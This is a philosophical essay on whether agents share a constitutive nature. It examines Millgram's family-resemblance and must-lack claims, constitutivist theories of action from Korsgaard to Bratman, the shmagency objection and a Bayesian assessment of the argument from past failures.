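# Does Agency Have a Fixed Nature? Family Resemblance, Necessary Openness and the Definition of Agents

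## The question and the terms it needs

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. Almost everyone would count a woman weighing up whether to change jobs as an agent. Philosophers disagree about whether cats, bacteria, companies and robots are agents, and, more basically, about whether agents have any defining feature in common. Elijah Millgram, a philosopher at the University of Utah, has argued that they do not. Kenneth Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, found two separate denials in Millgram's work, one much more far-reaching than the other, and accepted neither as it stands.

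Walden begins with the Stoic Cleanthes's advice to live in agreement with nature. But a person is at once an organism, a mammal, a primate and a member of a social species, and someone who would rather be a hermit can ask why the habits of his species should matter to him. Being an agent is harder to dismiss, because asking how to live is already something agents do. Some philosophers have therefore narrowed the advice to living in agreement with one's nature as an agent. Walden asks whether that version rules anything in or out. It can do so only if agents have a nature, so the question becomes whether a being must have any nontrivial features to count as an agent.

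### Agents and actions

If an agent is a being that can act, then what counts as an agent depends on what "act" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out that, in one very broad sense, anything that brings about a change in something else acts on it. A fire acts on the log it burns, and in this sense there are agents nearly everywhere. Ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense in which the fire does not. A tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle further distinguishes the things people do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater or making a phone call. The encyclopedia's *Action* uses these examples to separate three contrasts that the word "action" tends to blur.

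Most of the modern debate concerns intentional human action, and it often starts from a question of Ludwig Wittgenstein's. Whenever I raise my arm, it goes up, and he asked what remains of the raising once we take the upward movement away. If someone tickles me in my sleep, my arm may go up without my raising it, so raising my arm involves something more than the arm going up.

The usual answer, which philosophers call the standard conception, is that an agent is a being that can act intentionally. It goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. On this view, all other action depends on intentional action. Suppose you intentionally turn on the light and, without knowing it, alert a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something you did because, on Anscombe's and Davidson's way of counting actions, it is the same event as your turning on the light, under another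 description. The standard conception also ties acting intentionally closely to acting for a reason.

Davidson added the standard theory of what makes an action intentional, which is a causal one. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the Barber. He wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either pair of desire and belief would make sense of the trip, but Larry went for the haircut. Davidson argued that the only possible explanation of the difference is that the first pair caused him to go and the second did not. On this theory, an action is intentional when the right mental states cause it in the right way.

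The last phrase covers a well-known difficulty, and Davidson himself gave an example. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers have proposed many repairs, such as requiring that the desire keep guiding the movement while it happens.

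Others reject the standard account, or at least its claim to cover all agents. Some hold that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intention. Others think that requiring desires, beliefs and intentions is too demanding. In a 2009 proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barandiaran and colleagues count as an agent any unified thing, distinguishable from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal. They think that bacteria qualify, since a bacterium keeps itself going. Their definition also requires a metabolism, so it excludes robots. Davidson believed that only creatures with language have the attitudes that intentional action requires, which leaves only human beings. The class of agents may therefore be limited to language users or include single cells, depending on the definition.

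Walden's question would remain even if we settled the dispute by saying that there are several kinds of agency and that the standard theory describes one of them. Chess and tennis are different kinds of game, but we can still ask what makes both of them games. Most people in the debate have assumed that the corresponding question about agents has an answer, though they disagree about what it is. A post on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, describes the common thread of the discussion as the idea that the correct account, whatever it is, will be correct for all agents. Millgram surveyed one group of rival theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*. He concluded that their defenders disagree mainly about what counts as an action, and complained that they seldom explain what is wrong with the competing conceptions. Such disagreement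 does not show that there is no right answer, so Millgram's denials need arguments of their own.

### Kinds, natures and concepts

A kind is a class of things that we take to belong together, such as knives, squirrels, games or agents. A constitutive feature of a kind is one that a thing must have to belong to it. Being made for cutting is a good candidate for knives, but sharpness is not, because a blunt knife is still a knife, though a poor one. For squirrels, we would look to zoology, and Walden mentions their instincts to forage, nest and breed in the ways distinctive of squirrels. A squirrel that never manages to hide a nut is still a squirrel, so the drive to hide nuts is a better candidate than success at it. Many games have rules, opponents or a winner, but it is hard to name a feature that something must have to be a game.

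The word "must" in the definition matters because all the known members of a kind can share a feature that is not what makes them members. They can share it by accident or because they have a common history. For example, every human being who has wondered how to live has been a carbon-based lifeform, but it does not follow that an agent has to be one.

*Bounded Agency* (Millgram 2019) describes much recent work as trying to characterize the ideal agent, one that is completely an agent, and to understand our own imperfect agency by comparison with it. But a feature of the ideal agent need not be a constitutive feature in the sense just given. Someone might hold that a perfect agent is wholeheartedly committed to everything she does, and still agree that a half-hearted person is an agent. Walden asks what it takes to be an agent at all, which is less than it takes to be an ideal one.

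The features must also be more than trivial. Every agent can necessarily act, but this tells us nothing, because "a being that can act" is just what the word means. Games have trivial features too. The philosopher Renford Bambrough, quoted in the article *Philosophical Investigations 65ff*, described one traditional position as the claim that games have nothing in common except that we call them games. Sharing a name does not explain why anything deserves it. In *Philosophical Investigations*, the 1953 book that the article discusses, Wittgenstein dismissed a cleverer trick as only playing with words. The trick is to take the features that various members of a group have, join them with "or", and claim that all the members share the resulting property.

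With these two restrictions in place, the constitutive nature of a kind consists of all its non-trivial constitutive features. Walden calls these "interesting, non-trivial properties" that the thing necessarily has. Elsewhere he distinguishes trivial features, which we could find by analysing the concept, from substantive ones, which take investigation to discover. This test is rough, and applying it evenly matters. A critic who dismisses every feature that agents share as trivial will never find that agency has a nature, while one who dismisses none will find a nature just by defining the word "agent".

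A concept is a way of sorting things, while a kind is the things sorted. Someone who sorts minerals by colour and shine will group pyrite with gold. Her concept of gold is broader than a chemist's, but that doesn't change how the two minerals differ.

Writers in this debate move between the concept and the things it covers without much comment. Millgram says that "action" and "agent" are family-resemblance concepts, a term that comes from a comparison of Wittgenstein's. Walden explains what this means for "game" by talking about the class of games and what it lacks. Later he borrows an idea about art from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, notes that Gallie had presented it as an idea about the concept of art, and says that this need not worry us. The difference usually doesn't matter, but Constantine Sandis, in *Family Games*, calls the customary talk of "family resemblance concepts" problematic,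 and ignoring the difference can lead to at least one mistake. A loose concept can cover a unified kind. People identified gold by its look and weight long before anyone knew what all gold has in common at the level of atoms. Showing that we use the word "agent" loosely would therefore not by itself show that agents have nothing in common.

The reverse mistake is to treat a decision to tighten a concept as a discovery about the things it covers. Wittgenstein's example is the pace. Someone can define one pace as 75 centimetres, which is useful for some purposes, but people could already measure in paces, and the definition changed nobody's stride. In the same way, anyone may draw a sharp line around games or agents for a special purpose, but doing so doesn't show that the things inside the line had a common nature all along.

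### Two denials

The first denial takes games as its model. Wittgenstein asks his readers to look at whether games have something in common instead of insisting that they must. Chess and tennis are played to win, but nobody wins or loses when a child throws a ball at a wall and catches it. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but takes hardly any skill. As we pass from one group of games to the next, some similarities remain and others disappear, as with build, gait and eye colour in a family. He also compares these similarities to the fibres of a thread, which gets its strength from many fibres overlapping rather than from any one fibre running its whole length. Applied to agents, this gives the family-resemblance claim that overlapping similarities link agents and no single feature unifies them. The claim is about how things happen to be. As Walden says of games, the class in fact lacks the unity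 that a constitutive nature would require.

Computer programs are the model for the other denial. People write programs to solve problems, and they have kept inventing new ways of doing it. Wegner (1976) lists COBOL, a language for business computing, among the milestones of the 1950s and 1960s, along with Fortran and Lisp. He places structured programming, a discipline for organizing code, in the methodology of the 1970s. Someone who thought that programs are by nature written in COBOL would clearly have the facts wrong. Walden argues that he would also misunderstand what sort of thing a program is, because he would be treating one solution to a design problem as a permanent fact about all programs.

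If agency resembles programs in this respect, then philosophers who look for its fixed constitutive nature are making the same mistake, because no such nature existed in advance for them to discover. This is the must-lack claim, that agency, because of what it is, cannot have a fixed constitutive nature. Walden draws the claim from Millgram's longer comparison of styles of programming with theories of action.

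The family-resemblance claim and the must-lack claim differ in what would count against them. If somebody found a substantial feature that unified all games, Wittgenstein would have been wrong about games, and a similar discovery about agents would refute the family-resemblance claim. The must-lack claim could survive such a discovery. Suppose that every program in the world had been written in COBOL for one year in the 1960s. All programs would then have shared a substantial feature, but it would still have been a mistake to think that they had to share it. A defender of the must-lack claim can say the same about any way of acting that all agents currently happen to share.

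Walden also words the must-lack claim in a deliberately paradoxical way, calling agency "a kind whose constitutive nature it is to lack a constitutive nature". Taken literally, this means that agency both has a constitutive nature and lacks one. Walden thinks the problem goes deeper than the wording, but he does not conclude that the claim is false.

Whether agency has a fixed nature matters for ethics because, as Millgram (2013) observes in *Segmented Agency*, a great many arguments in moral philosophy depend on what an agent is. Constitutivists, for example, argue that some norms bind every agent because following or aiming at them is part of being an agent. They would lose their usual starting point if agency had no fixed nature. The question also matters to anyone who has to define "agent". If agents have no common nature to describe, people choose a definition to suit a purpose, and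 we can judge it only by how well it serves that purpose.

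## Accounts on which agency has a definite nature

Philosophers who think that agency has a constitutive nature usually look for it in action. In his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millgram traces much of their work to one line of thought. Practical reasoning is working out what to do, and to do something is to act, so the features of action should determine what counts as a good reason for acting. To find those features, these philosophers contrast action in the full sense with mere activity, such as fidgeting. They disagree about how the two differ, and so about which norms, if any, hold for every agent.

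### Six proposals

Candace Vogler, who follows Anscombe, finds the nature of action in its steps. If somebody asks why you are chopping hazelnuts and you answer that you are making a salad, you place the chopping within a larger action. You then slice persimmons, add watercress and toss everything with the dressing, and you are done. Vogler holds that nearly every action we care about has this structure, a series of steps toward a point where the action stops, though she allows that something as simple as a blink may have no steps. We can also use the structure to test whether an action is rational. Chopping makes sense while the salad still needs nuts, but not if you obsessively continue after the salad is finished.

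Vogler's argument begins with instrumentalism, the view that all reasons for action are reasons to take the means to some end. Critics have attacked this view for decades, yet it remains the default, so Vogler infers that it contains an insight its defenders have put badly. She restates it as a claim about actions instead of desires and other states of mind. Other considerations can shape or restrain an action only if there is already an action, with its steps. So if you have a reason of some other sort to do something, you also have a step-by-step reason to do it, but you can have a step-by-step reason without having any other sort. For ethics, this means that someone can meet the only standard that binds every agent and still be thoroughly wicked.

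Christine Korsgaard sets a much stricter standard for action. She thinks an action must have an owner, and that I own what I do only when I produce it as a whole person. If only a part of me produces the movement, it merely resembles an action. In her view, we can draw this distinction only if the person identifies with a principle that determines the choice and is universal in form. The principle connects an act with its purpose. Setting the table is a mere act, while setting it in order to be ready before the guests arrive is an action. Because the principle must be universal, Korsgaard derives a Kantian test, which is roughly that everyone could act on the principle together without defeating its purpose. Philosophers usually take that test to rule out lying and to require helping others, so she and Vogler disagree sharply about whether a rational agent can be a villain.

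Korsgaard compares a person to a state with a constitution, and Millgram uses the comparison to object to her view. A state that wanted to be the author of everything within its borders would be totalitarian. Liberal states leave much to markets, where competitors work against one another within rules and nobody can attribute the outcome to the state. Millgram asks why a person's inner life shouldn't work the same way. Korsgaard replies that nobody can choose to have a character whose unity is contingent and unstable, but Millgram finds her argument for this too opaque to reconstruct without controversy.

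David Velleman also starts from ownership, but he looks at how people disown what they do, as when someone says it was just the alcohol talking. Harry Frankfurt had suggested that a desire is fully mine if I want it to move me. But I might disown this second desire as well, and then whatever I bring in to support it. Velleman thinks the regress stops only at a motive that nobody could disown and still be an agent. The obvious candidate is a desire to act for reasons, but Velleman also wants to explain what reasons for action are, and it would be circular to say that they are whatever serves a desire to act for reasons. He proposes instead that agents aim to make sense to themselves, and that a good reason is one that makes an action intelligible to the person doing it. When Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut, he understands why he is going, and on Velleman's view his interest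 in understanding himself is part of what moves him to go.

Many readers find it hard to believe Velleman's view that an agent must have a drive to understand itself. Millgram mentions lecturers who see students in large introductory classes who don't seem to care about understanding much at all. This is a weak objection, since a bored student may still be disturbed to find himself in the kitchen with no idea why he went there. A more serious problem is that Velleman supports his view partly with psychological research on how people avoid inconsistency. Even if all human beings have a drive to understand themselves, it doesn't follow that an agent must have one.

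Paul Katsafanas, who draws on Nietzsche, argues that every agent is committed to seeking challenges. He holds that all actions come from drives and that drives never stay satisfied. Someone with a drive to shop brings home a trinket, loses interest in it, and after a while wants a new shirt. Katsafanas concludes that drives are really directed at meeting and overcoming resistance. He also holds that when we choose, we aspire to approve of what we are doing, and to go on approving even if we learned everything that moved us. Since our drives are part of what moves us, he argues, we are committed to approving of how they work, and therefore to preferring harder goals to easier ones so long as we can attain them. Schopenhauer also thought that people strive without end, but he found this a nightmare. A person might want to approve of what moves her, examine it, and conclude that she can't.

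Tamar Schapiro models action on games and similar practices. Hitting a ball over a fence is a home run only under the rules of a game such as baseball, and some reasons also depend on a practice. In squash, if your opponent's head is between your racket and the ball, you have a reason to stop and replay the point, even though hitting him would win it. Schapiro thinks that all actions are moves in a completely general practice, which Millgram calls "Intendo", and that agents are its players. On her view, reasons exist only within this practice, so any requirement it places on reasons applies to all of them. Like Korsgaard, she argues for a requirement of universality.

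Her account has difficulty with a traditional test case, in which a murderer comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is at home. Schapiro permits lying to him because he is refusing to take part in the practice. But on her account, morality is supposed to bind everyone because nobody can refuse to take part. She answers that the murderer betrays the practice without leaving it. That may be right, but as Millgram says, she has yet to explain how betraying the practice differs from leaving it.

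Michael Bratman builds agency out of plans and policies. A plan, in his sense, is an intention that you can be expected to carry out unless you have a special reason to reconsider it. A policy is an open-ended plan for situations of a certain kind, and some policies settle how to weigh other considerations. Millgram gives the example of a hiring committee that decides to give a candidate's field a great deal of weight, to use affirmative action only to break ties, and to ignore rank. An individual can likewise have a policy about which of her desires to treat as reasons. Bratman thinks that she governs herself when she acts on such a policy, provided it doesn't conflict with her other policies of this sort. He argues that if psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time, then her long-standing policies help to make her who she is, because they link what she decided years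 ago to what she does now. A desire that her policies endorse is therefore really hers.

Bratman offers this as a model of self-governing agency and does not claim that every agent must fit it. Millgram notes that, for all Bratman has shown, other psychological structures might do the same job. Bratman's caution seems wise, since planning suits some surroundings much better than others. In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram credits Vogler with observing that planning works well in a society where other people and institutions also plan and where people have some resources in reserve. It does little for someone so poor that small unexpected expenses keep upsetting her plans, or for someone living in a failed state. (Millgram also objects that people live their lives in segments, but that objection belongs to his case for the must-lack claim.) Because Bratman makes no claim about all agents, an agent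 without policies is not a counterexample to his view, and his view does not give agency a constitutive feature.

### From the nature of agency to norms

Suppose that one of the more ambitious proposals is correct. Constitutivists would then argue roughly as follows:

1. Agency has a constitutive feature F, such as an aim or a principle.
2. Nobody who asks what to do can step outside agency.
3. So F sets a standard for everyone who asks what to do.

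When someone asks why she should follow a norm, it seems that we can answer only by citing another norm, which she can question in the same way. Silverstein (2015) explains in *The Shmagency Question* that constitutivists hope to find a norm whose authority does not depend on another norm. If being subject to that norm is part of what it is to act, then an agent has no grounds from which to challenge it.

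A feature that every agent has can still be a standard that some agents fall short of, because an agent can have an aim without achieving it, like the squirrel that never manages to hide a nut. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, applies this to Velleman's view, on which every action has to come partly from the drive for self-understanding, and is better as an action the more self-understanding it brings. Similarly, a chess move that overlooks a checkmate is a poor move but still a move in chess.

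The second step needs more support, because people do stop being agents, for example when they fall asleep or die. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, argues that agency is inescapable in a different sense. Everything else we take part in falls within agency, and so does moving from one activity to another. You can also stop playing chess to think about whether to play, but you cannot suspend your agency to think about whether to be an agent, because only agents weigh reasons for action. A person wondering whether to take a sleeping pill is weighing such reasons, and if she decides to take it, she has to remain an agent until she has swallowed it.

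### Why be an agent?

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that none of this would give F any authority. He grants, for the sake of argument, whatever account of agency the constitutivist prefers. Silverstein illustrates the objection with a game of chess in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the best move on the board, but the players should get out. The rules of chess don't settle whether they have a reason to be playing. Enoch thinks that, similarly, F matters to me only if I have a reason to be an agent, and that F cannot provide that reason.

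He imagines someone who says, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". A shmagent is very similar to an agent but lacks F, and it performs "shmactions" instead of actions. It can agree with Korsgaard that an agent must aim to constitute himself as a whole person, and then ask why it should want to be an agent. If constitutivists have no answer, their norms bind only those who happen to have a reason to be agents. If their answer comes from outside the nature of agency, then the nature of agency is not the ultimate source of norms. Starting from a wider category that includes both agents and shmagents doesn't solve the problem because, as Ferrero points out, we can imagine someone who is indifferent to that category too.

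Ferrero replies that the shmagent cannot make this speech and mean it. Anyone who challenges a norm and asks for reasons is already doing the sort of thing that makes someone an agent. A being that had nothing to do with agency might produce the same sounds, but only as a trained parrot might. Enoch had anticipated this kind of answer and suggested that the shmagent could be an unwilling participant who can't leave agency but takes part half-heartedly. Ferrero doubts that this is possible. People can pretend to play chess while pursuing some other goal, but they pretend intentionally, so a person who pretends to be an agent is already an agent.

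This answers the shmagent as an opponent in a debate, but it is less clear that it solves the problem. In a passage that Ferrero quotes, Enoch says that dealing with scepticism means resolving a paradox in our own commitments, whether or not anyone holds the sceptical view. He develops the comparison with scepticism in his second paper on the subject, *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), where he imagines a philosopher who argues, in a paper, that writing papers is intellectually corrupting. Her position may be awkward, but everyone else who writes papers still has to answer her argument. Ferrero can accept this. He agrees that somebody might find an inconsistency from within agency, but he thinks that the critic has to produce one, and that imagining a shmagent doesn't do so.

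Silverstein thinks that constitutivists should stop talking about inescapability. Anything I do to leave my office, I do in my office, but I can still leave. He relies instead on Velleman's distinction between two questions. One is an agent's question about whether to remain an agent. This question makes sense, and people ask versions of it when they choose between a general and a local anaesthetic, or consider throwing themselves on a grenade to save their comrades. But these people want reasons for action, and the constitutive norm of action can provide them. The answer may sometimes be to stop being an agent, which doesn't undermine the norm. If all action aimed at pleasure, for example, people might still get more pleasure by ceasing to pursue it for a while.

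Silverstein thinks that the other question, which concerns a being that is not an agent, only appears to make sense. A person who is fast asleep has no reason to wake up, because she cannot wake up for a reason. Saying that shmagents have reasons for shmaction doesn't help, because we could just as well say that rocks perform "ractions" without having discovered a new kind of reason.

This reply assumes that only a being capable of reasoning can have reasons, which Enoch sometimes appears to reject. Someone who thinks that a squirrel has a reason to run from a fire will probably side with him. Paakkunainen avoids the dispute by allowing that the shmagent's question makes sense but denying that constitutivists have to answer it. A tomato is red, roughly, because of how its surface reflects light, and the surface properties responsible need not themselves be red. Similarly, F might make certain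 considerations reasons for action even if nobody has a prior reason to possess F.

I cannot dismiss constitutivism, then, just by asking why I should be an agent. But Enoch's objection does show that the three-step argument is incomplete. Paakkunainen imagines a game of stealing food from children that a player cannot stop playing. The player still has no reason to steal the food. If being unable to give up an aim doesn't by itself give the player a reason, we need to know why it would give an agent one. Silverstein fills the gap with the further claim that being suitably related to F is simply what it is to be a reason for action. That claim would complete the argument, but it is substantial, and the first two steps do not establish it.

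### Two senses of "agency"

Even if that claim is true, the argument could still fail by equivocating on "agency", a charge Walden reports in Tiffany's (2012) terms. In the second step, "agency" means whatever anyone needs in order to ask what to do. Ferrero, who defends this step, describes it only as the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to reasons and to ask for and give them. In the first step, "agency" means something richer that includes F. If a person can have the thinner kind of agency without the richer kind, F is optional for her and the conclusion does not follow.

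Someone whose motives compete like traders in a market might get a job offer, ask friends what they think, weigh the salary against the commute, and accept. She can clearly ask what to do and respond to the answer, but nothing in this example implies that she has identified with a universal principle. Korsgaard could insist that she is not an agent in the full sense, but then a person can deliberate without full agency. Katsafanas has a similar problem with a man who wants an easy life and so thinks carefully about which of two jobs would be easier.

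The replies to Enoch do not settle this. Silverstein points out that if F is what enables agents to act for reasons, then a being without F would be nothing like an agent. He compares the shmagent to "shmess", a game supposedly just like chess except that it has no pieces, no board and different rules. This is a fair answer to Enoch, who had granted the constitutivist's account of agency. Someone who makes the charge of equivocation has not granted it, and wants to know why acting for reasons requires F. Silverstein treats the complaint that the aim of agency is too slight to yield substantial norms as a separate objection, which he answers elsewhere. Ferrero likewise says that his defence does not address whether anyone can derive such norms from the nature of agency.

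Still, a constitutivist may use a thin notion of agency in one step and a rich one in another if they can prove that anyone with the thin sort must also have the rich sort. Korsgaard tries to prove this with her argument about whole persons, and Velleman with his argument that only one motive can stop the regress. The charge against each constitutivist is therefore only as strong as the case against their attempted proof. That case looks fairly strong for Korsgaard, Katsafanas and Schapiro, because each needs a step that a deliberating person seems free to reject.

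Vogler and Velleman are in a better position, partly because they claim less. It is hard to imagine getting anything done without taking steps toward it, although Millgram thinks even this feature has significant exceptions. Vogler derives no morality from this feature, and Velleman calls his own moral conclusion only "kinda Kantian". He expects that people who want to understand themselves will gradually become simpler and easier to understand, and that Kantian morality will come to fit them reasonably well. This prediction is a weaker result than a norm that binds every agent now. Other constitutivists, as Paakkunainen notes, aim only at modest norms such as taking the means to one's ends. These less ambitious versions of the argument are the most likely to survive, if any do.

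A constitutivist could also concede that the richer sort of agency is optional and argue that we have good reason to choose it anyway. Millgram describes this as the practical alternative to showing that, as a matter of metaphysical fact, we can do nothing else. Schapiro, for instance, thinks we would lose a great deal of value if we gave up the world that our practices create. She may well be right, but then the value of that world gives us a reason to be agents of the richer sort, and Enoch's complaint was that constitutivists need a reason from outside the nature of agency.

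None of this shows that agency lacks a constitutive nature. A critic can find an equivocation in Korsgaard's argument and an unsupported step in Katsafanas's, but these are faults in particular arguments. As Walden points out, a better argument could always come along that identifies the true nature of agency and derives something interesting from it. To rule this out, a critic would have to show something about agency itself, as Millgram tries to do and as Walden later does in a different way.

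## The case that agents share no unifying feature

Millgram's more modest argument applies Wittgenstein's point about games to agents. He presents it in "Pluralism about Action", a 2010 chapter from which Walden quotes the central claims. Millgram writes that even if people could do nothing but play games, we could not conclude that there is any particular thing they all do, because no substantive claim is true of all games. If agents resemble games in this respect, constitutivists may be right that nobody can step outside agency, but nothing will follow about how to live. The argument depends on what Wittgenstein showed about games and on whether the same is true of agents.

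### What the passage on games shows

Wittgenstein's real interest was language. In his first book, the *Tractatus*, he looked for a form common to all propositions. In the *Investigations*, he admits that he is no longer looking for something common to all instances of language. Kuusela's *Wittgenstein and the unity of good* describes games as the less controversial example that Wittgenstein uses to explain why. In section 66, he advises readers to look and see whether games have something in common. In section 67, he compares the similarities among games to those among members of a family, then extends the idea to numbers. We call some things numbers because they are directly related to things already called numbers, and others because they are indirectly related to them.

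Wittgenstein makes a convincing case that things can share a name without sharing a feature. We learn the word "game" from examples and apply it to new cases, and other people understand us, although none of us has a definition. So a philosopher cannot simply assume that agents must have something in common. But this doesn't show that games have nothing in common, since someone who looks at a dozen games and finds no common feature may have overlooked one.

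Bernard Suits thought that Wittgenstein had done exactly that. Sandis reports in *Family Games* that Suits, in *The Grasshopper*, complained that Wittgenstein "saw very little" and offered a definition of his own. Roughly, to play a game is to try voluntarily to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she accepts rules that forbid this because she wants to play golf. The definition fits a surprising number of games, but it fits ring-a-ring-a-roses less well, since it's hard to say what the children are trying to achieve or what stands in their way.

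Coliva (2025), in *Morphology, Knowledge and understanding*, gives a compact version of Wittgenstein's case using only two features, whether an activity has winners and losers and whether you can do it alone. Tennis has winners and losers, but you can't play it alone. Solitaire has both features. Children can play with dolls alone, and nobody wins. Tennis and playing with dolls therefore share neither feature, but each shares one with solitaire. Following Friedrich Waismann, who planned a book with Wittgenstein, Coliva stresses these intermediate links. She thinks even sympathetic philosophers often miss them and assume that the members of a family must all share some minimal core, or that each must resemble a typical member.

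### A toy case

Suppose that the world contains only three agents. Ann makes plans and aims at self-understanding, Bob aims at self-understanding and seeks challenges, and Cleo makes plans and seeks challenges. Each pair shares one feature, but none of these three features belongs to all three agents.

However, "has at least two of a, b and c" is true of all three. So is "has a or b", since Ann has both, Bob has b and Cleo has a. If properties like these counted as unifying features, the family-resemblance claim would be false of Ann, Bob and Cleo, and of every other finite group, because we can always join the members' features with "or". Wittgenstein dismissed that move as playing with words. The claim is worth discussing only if it excludes such properties.

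A definition that contains the word "or" can still pick out things with a common feature. A parent is a mother or a father, but every parent has a child. And we could invent a single word for "has a or b" without making Ann, Bob and Cleo any more alike. A better test is whether anything apart from our list of features explains why the things it covers belong together. Perhaps any two of the three features, but not one alone, enable a creature to keep working on a project when it meets difficulties. In that case, this ability unites the three agents, and counting features is only a convenient way to detect it. If nothing explains why two features are enough, then "at least two" is a cut-off that somebody chose.

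Calling something an agent exactly when it has at least two of the features is still a definition. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition that can be applied mechanically to new creatures. Someone who accepts it can consistently say that agents share no unifying feature, but can't also say, as Wittgenstein does of games, that no boundary closes the concept. Kuusela reports that when someone suggests defining "number" as the sum of all the kinds of number, Wittgenstein answers that he could use the word that way, but can also use it with its boundary left open. A list of kinds would have excluded complex numbers if it had been drawn up before mathematicians accepted them.

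A different problem with an open boundary is that it is hard to see what we could keep out. Suppose we discover Dev, who has c and d, and then Ed, who has d and e. Dev can join the family because he shares c with Bob and Cleo, and Ed can join because he shares d with Dev, although Ed has nothing in common with Ann, Bob or Cleo. We could keep adding members this way. Coliva points out that wars have winners and losers, that people keep diaries alone, and that investing in the stock market has both features, yet we don't normally count any of these as games. She answers that our purposes and needs limit how far we extend the word in practice. We presumably leave out wars because people die in them, although people also die in Russian roulette, which we count as a game.

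It is reasonable to say that our purposes decide which resemblances make something a game, because people use the word "game" for their own purposes and could have used it a little differently. The same claim is harder to accept about agents. It would make whether a beetle can act partly a question about what we find useful to say, but many people who disagree about this believe their disagreement is about the beetle itself.

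### Exceptions to the proposed marks of action

According to Walden, Millgram's main evidence that agents form a family is that every interesting claim about what distinguishes them has significant exceptions. This is true of constitutivists' proposals and of some much more modest claims, such as that an action makes progress toward an end point or divides into smaller actions.

Millgram's other work contains examples of both exceptions. In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram describes a politician who is committed to serving his constituents and keeps revising his idea of what that involves as he deals with them. He will never finish serving them. The other exception concerns how far actions divide into smaller actions. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump poisoned water to a house. He also contracts the muscles in his arm, but he can't say how he does it. As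 Millgram explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe concludes that contracting the muscles is not a further intentional action within the larger one. Michael Thompson, who also draws on her work, holds instead that actions always consist of smaller actions.

Neither example settles the matter. Thompson could agree about the muscles but point out that the man has to lift his arm halfway before he can lift it all the way, and that lifting it halfway is something he does. Someone who thinks actions have end points could say that the politician performs many actions, such as casting votes and attending meetings, and that serving his constituents is just a name for the series. I find this second reply less convincing, since serving his constituents explains most of the votes and meetings, and he would say that was what he was doing with his life if you asked him. But it does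 show that an example counts as an exception only if we already agree that it is an action.

Coliva finds the same difficulty in debates about knowledge. Some people can reliably tell the sex of a chick without being able to say how. If you think knowledge requires giving reasons, you will say that they don't know the chick's sex, but if you think it requires only a reliable method, you will say that they do. This case is a counterexample to the first theory only for someone who already leans toward the second. Exceptions also rule out only one proposed feature at a time. In the toy case, we could show that none of a, b and c belongs to all three agents and still miss a feature that does.

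Millgram may have found such a feature himself. In *Bounded Agency* he compares kicking a ball across a car park with walking across it. A gust of wind or a group of children can easily stop the ball, but a person walking to her car leans into the wind and goes around the children. He calls this capacity to stay on course "determination" and thinks it applies to reasons as well as to physical obstacles. A friend of his who has decided to keep some time free of work has to keep resisting good reasons to work. Millgram also describes agents that run on desires, on plans or on feelings about how things are going. Each design works well only in some surroundings, but where it works, the agent shows determination.

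Millgram says that he is not defining agency when he attributes determination to agents. But the family-resemblance claim also denies that agents share any substantive feature, and determination looks substantive. Millgram could answer that he announced at the start that he would use "agent" in a narrower sense than usual, so determination belongs to the agents he chose to discuss. That seems right, since someone who sets out to visit a friend and turns back at the first drop of rain has still acted, though with hardly any determination. Millgram allows for very brief actions, in which determination amounts to briefly resisting distractions and second thoughts. If he extends this idea to cover the person who turned back, he will have something close to a common feature of all agents. Otherwise, determination has exceptions too.

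### Arguing from past failures

A constitutivist can treat each exception as an isolated failure and keep looking. Walden therefore considers strengthening the case with an argument that Millgram does not quite state. Every attempt to say what agents have in common has failed, so we have reason to expect future attempts to fail too. Walden calls this a pessimistic induction. Coliva makes a similar suggestion about knowledge. Philosophers have been looking for a definition since Plato's *Theaetetus*, in which Socrates rejects a list of examples and asks what they share. After a couple of millennia, she thinks, we should suspect the method.

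Walden rejects the induction about agents. An induction is persuasive only if the class it covers is fairly uniform. If agents are too varied to have a common nature, as the family-resemblance claim holds, Walden thinks they are also too varied to support an induction, so anyone who accepts the conclusion would have to give up the argument for it. He considers games a safer case because people made them. We can therefore be more confident that games share no hidden deep nature, but assuming this about agency would beg the question.

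This reply is too quick, because the pessimistic induction is about attempts to find a definition, and only those attempts need to be alike. The reply would work against someone who had examined a hundred agents and drawn a conclusion about the next one. If you search a house several times for your passport and don't find it, you have good reason to think it's not there, however little the things in the house resemble one another. A sceptic doesn't have to assume that agents are varied. She can suppose, for the sake of argument, that they have a common nature, and then point out that somebody would probably have found it by now.

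How strong this argument is depends on the word "probably". Let p be the probability that we gave to a common nature before considering the record, and let q be the probability that every attempt to find it would have failed even if it existed. If there is no common nature, every attempt is bound to fail. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of a common nature, given the failures, is then

pq / (pq + 1 − p).

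Suppose we begin undecided, with p at one half. If a common nature would very likely have been found by now, so that q is only 0.2, the failures lower its probability to about 0.17. If it could easily have stayed hidden, so that q is 0.9, they lower it only to about 0.47.

For agency, q is probably quite high. The attempts were not independent, because most of them started from the same examples, so the later failures add little evidence to the first. Elisabeth Pacherie notes that philosophers have tended to take intentional human action as their paradigm, and that this makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. There are also fewer failed attempts to find what agents share than there seem to be. Bratman never claimed that every agent has policies, and Enoch's objection to constitutivism grants that agency has a nature and asks why we should care about it.

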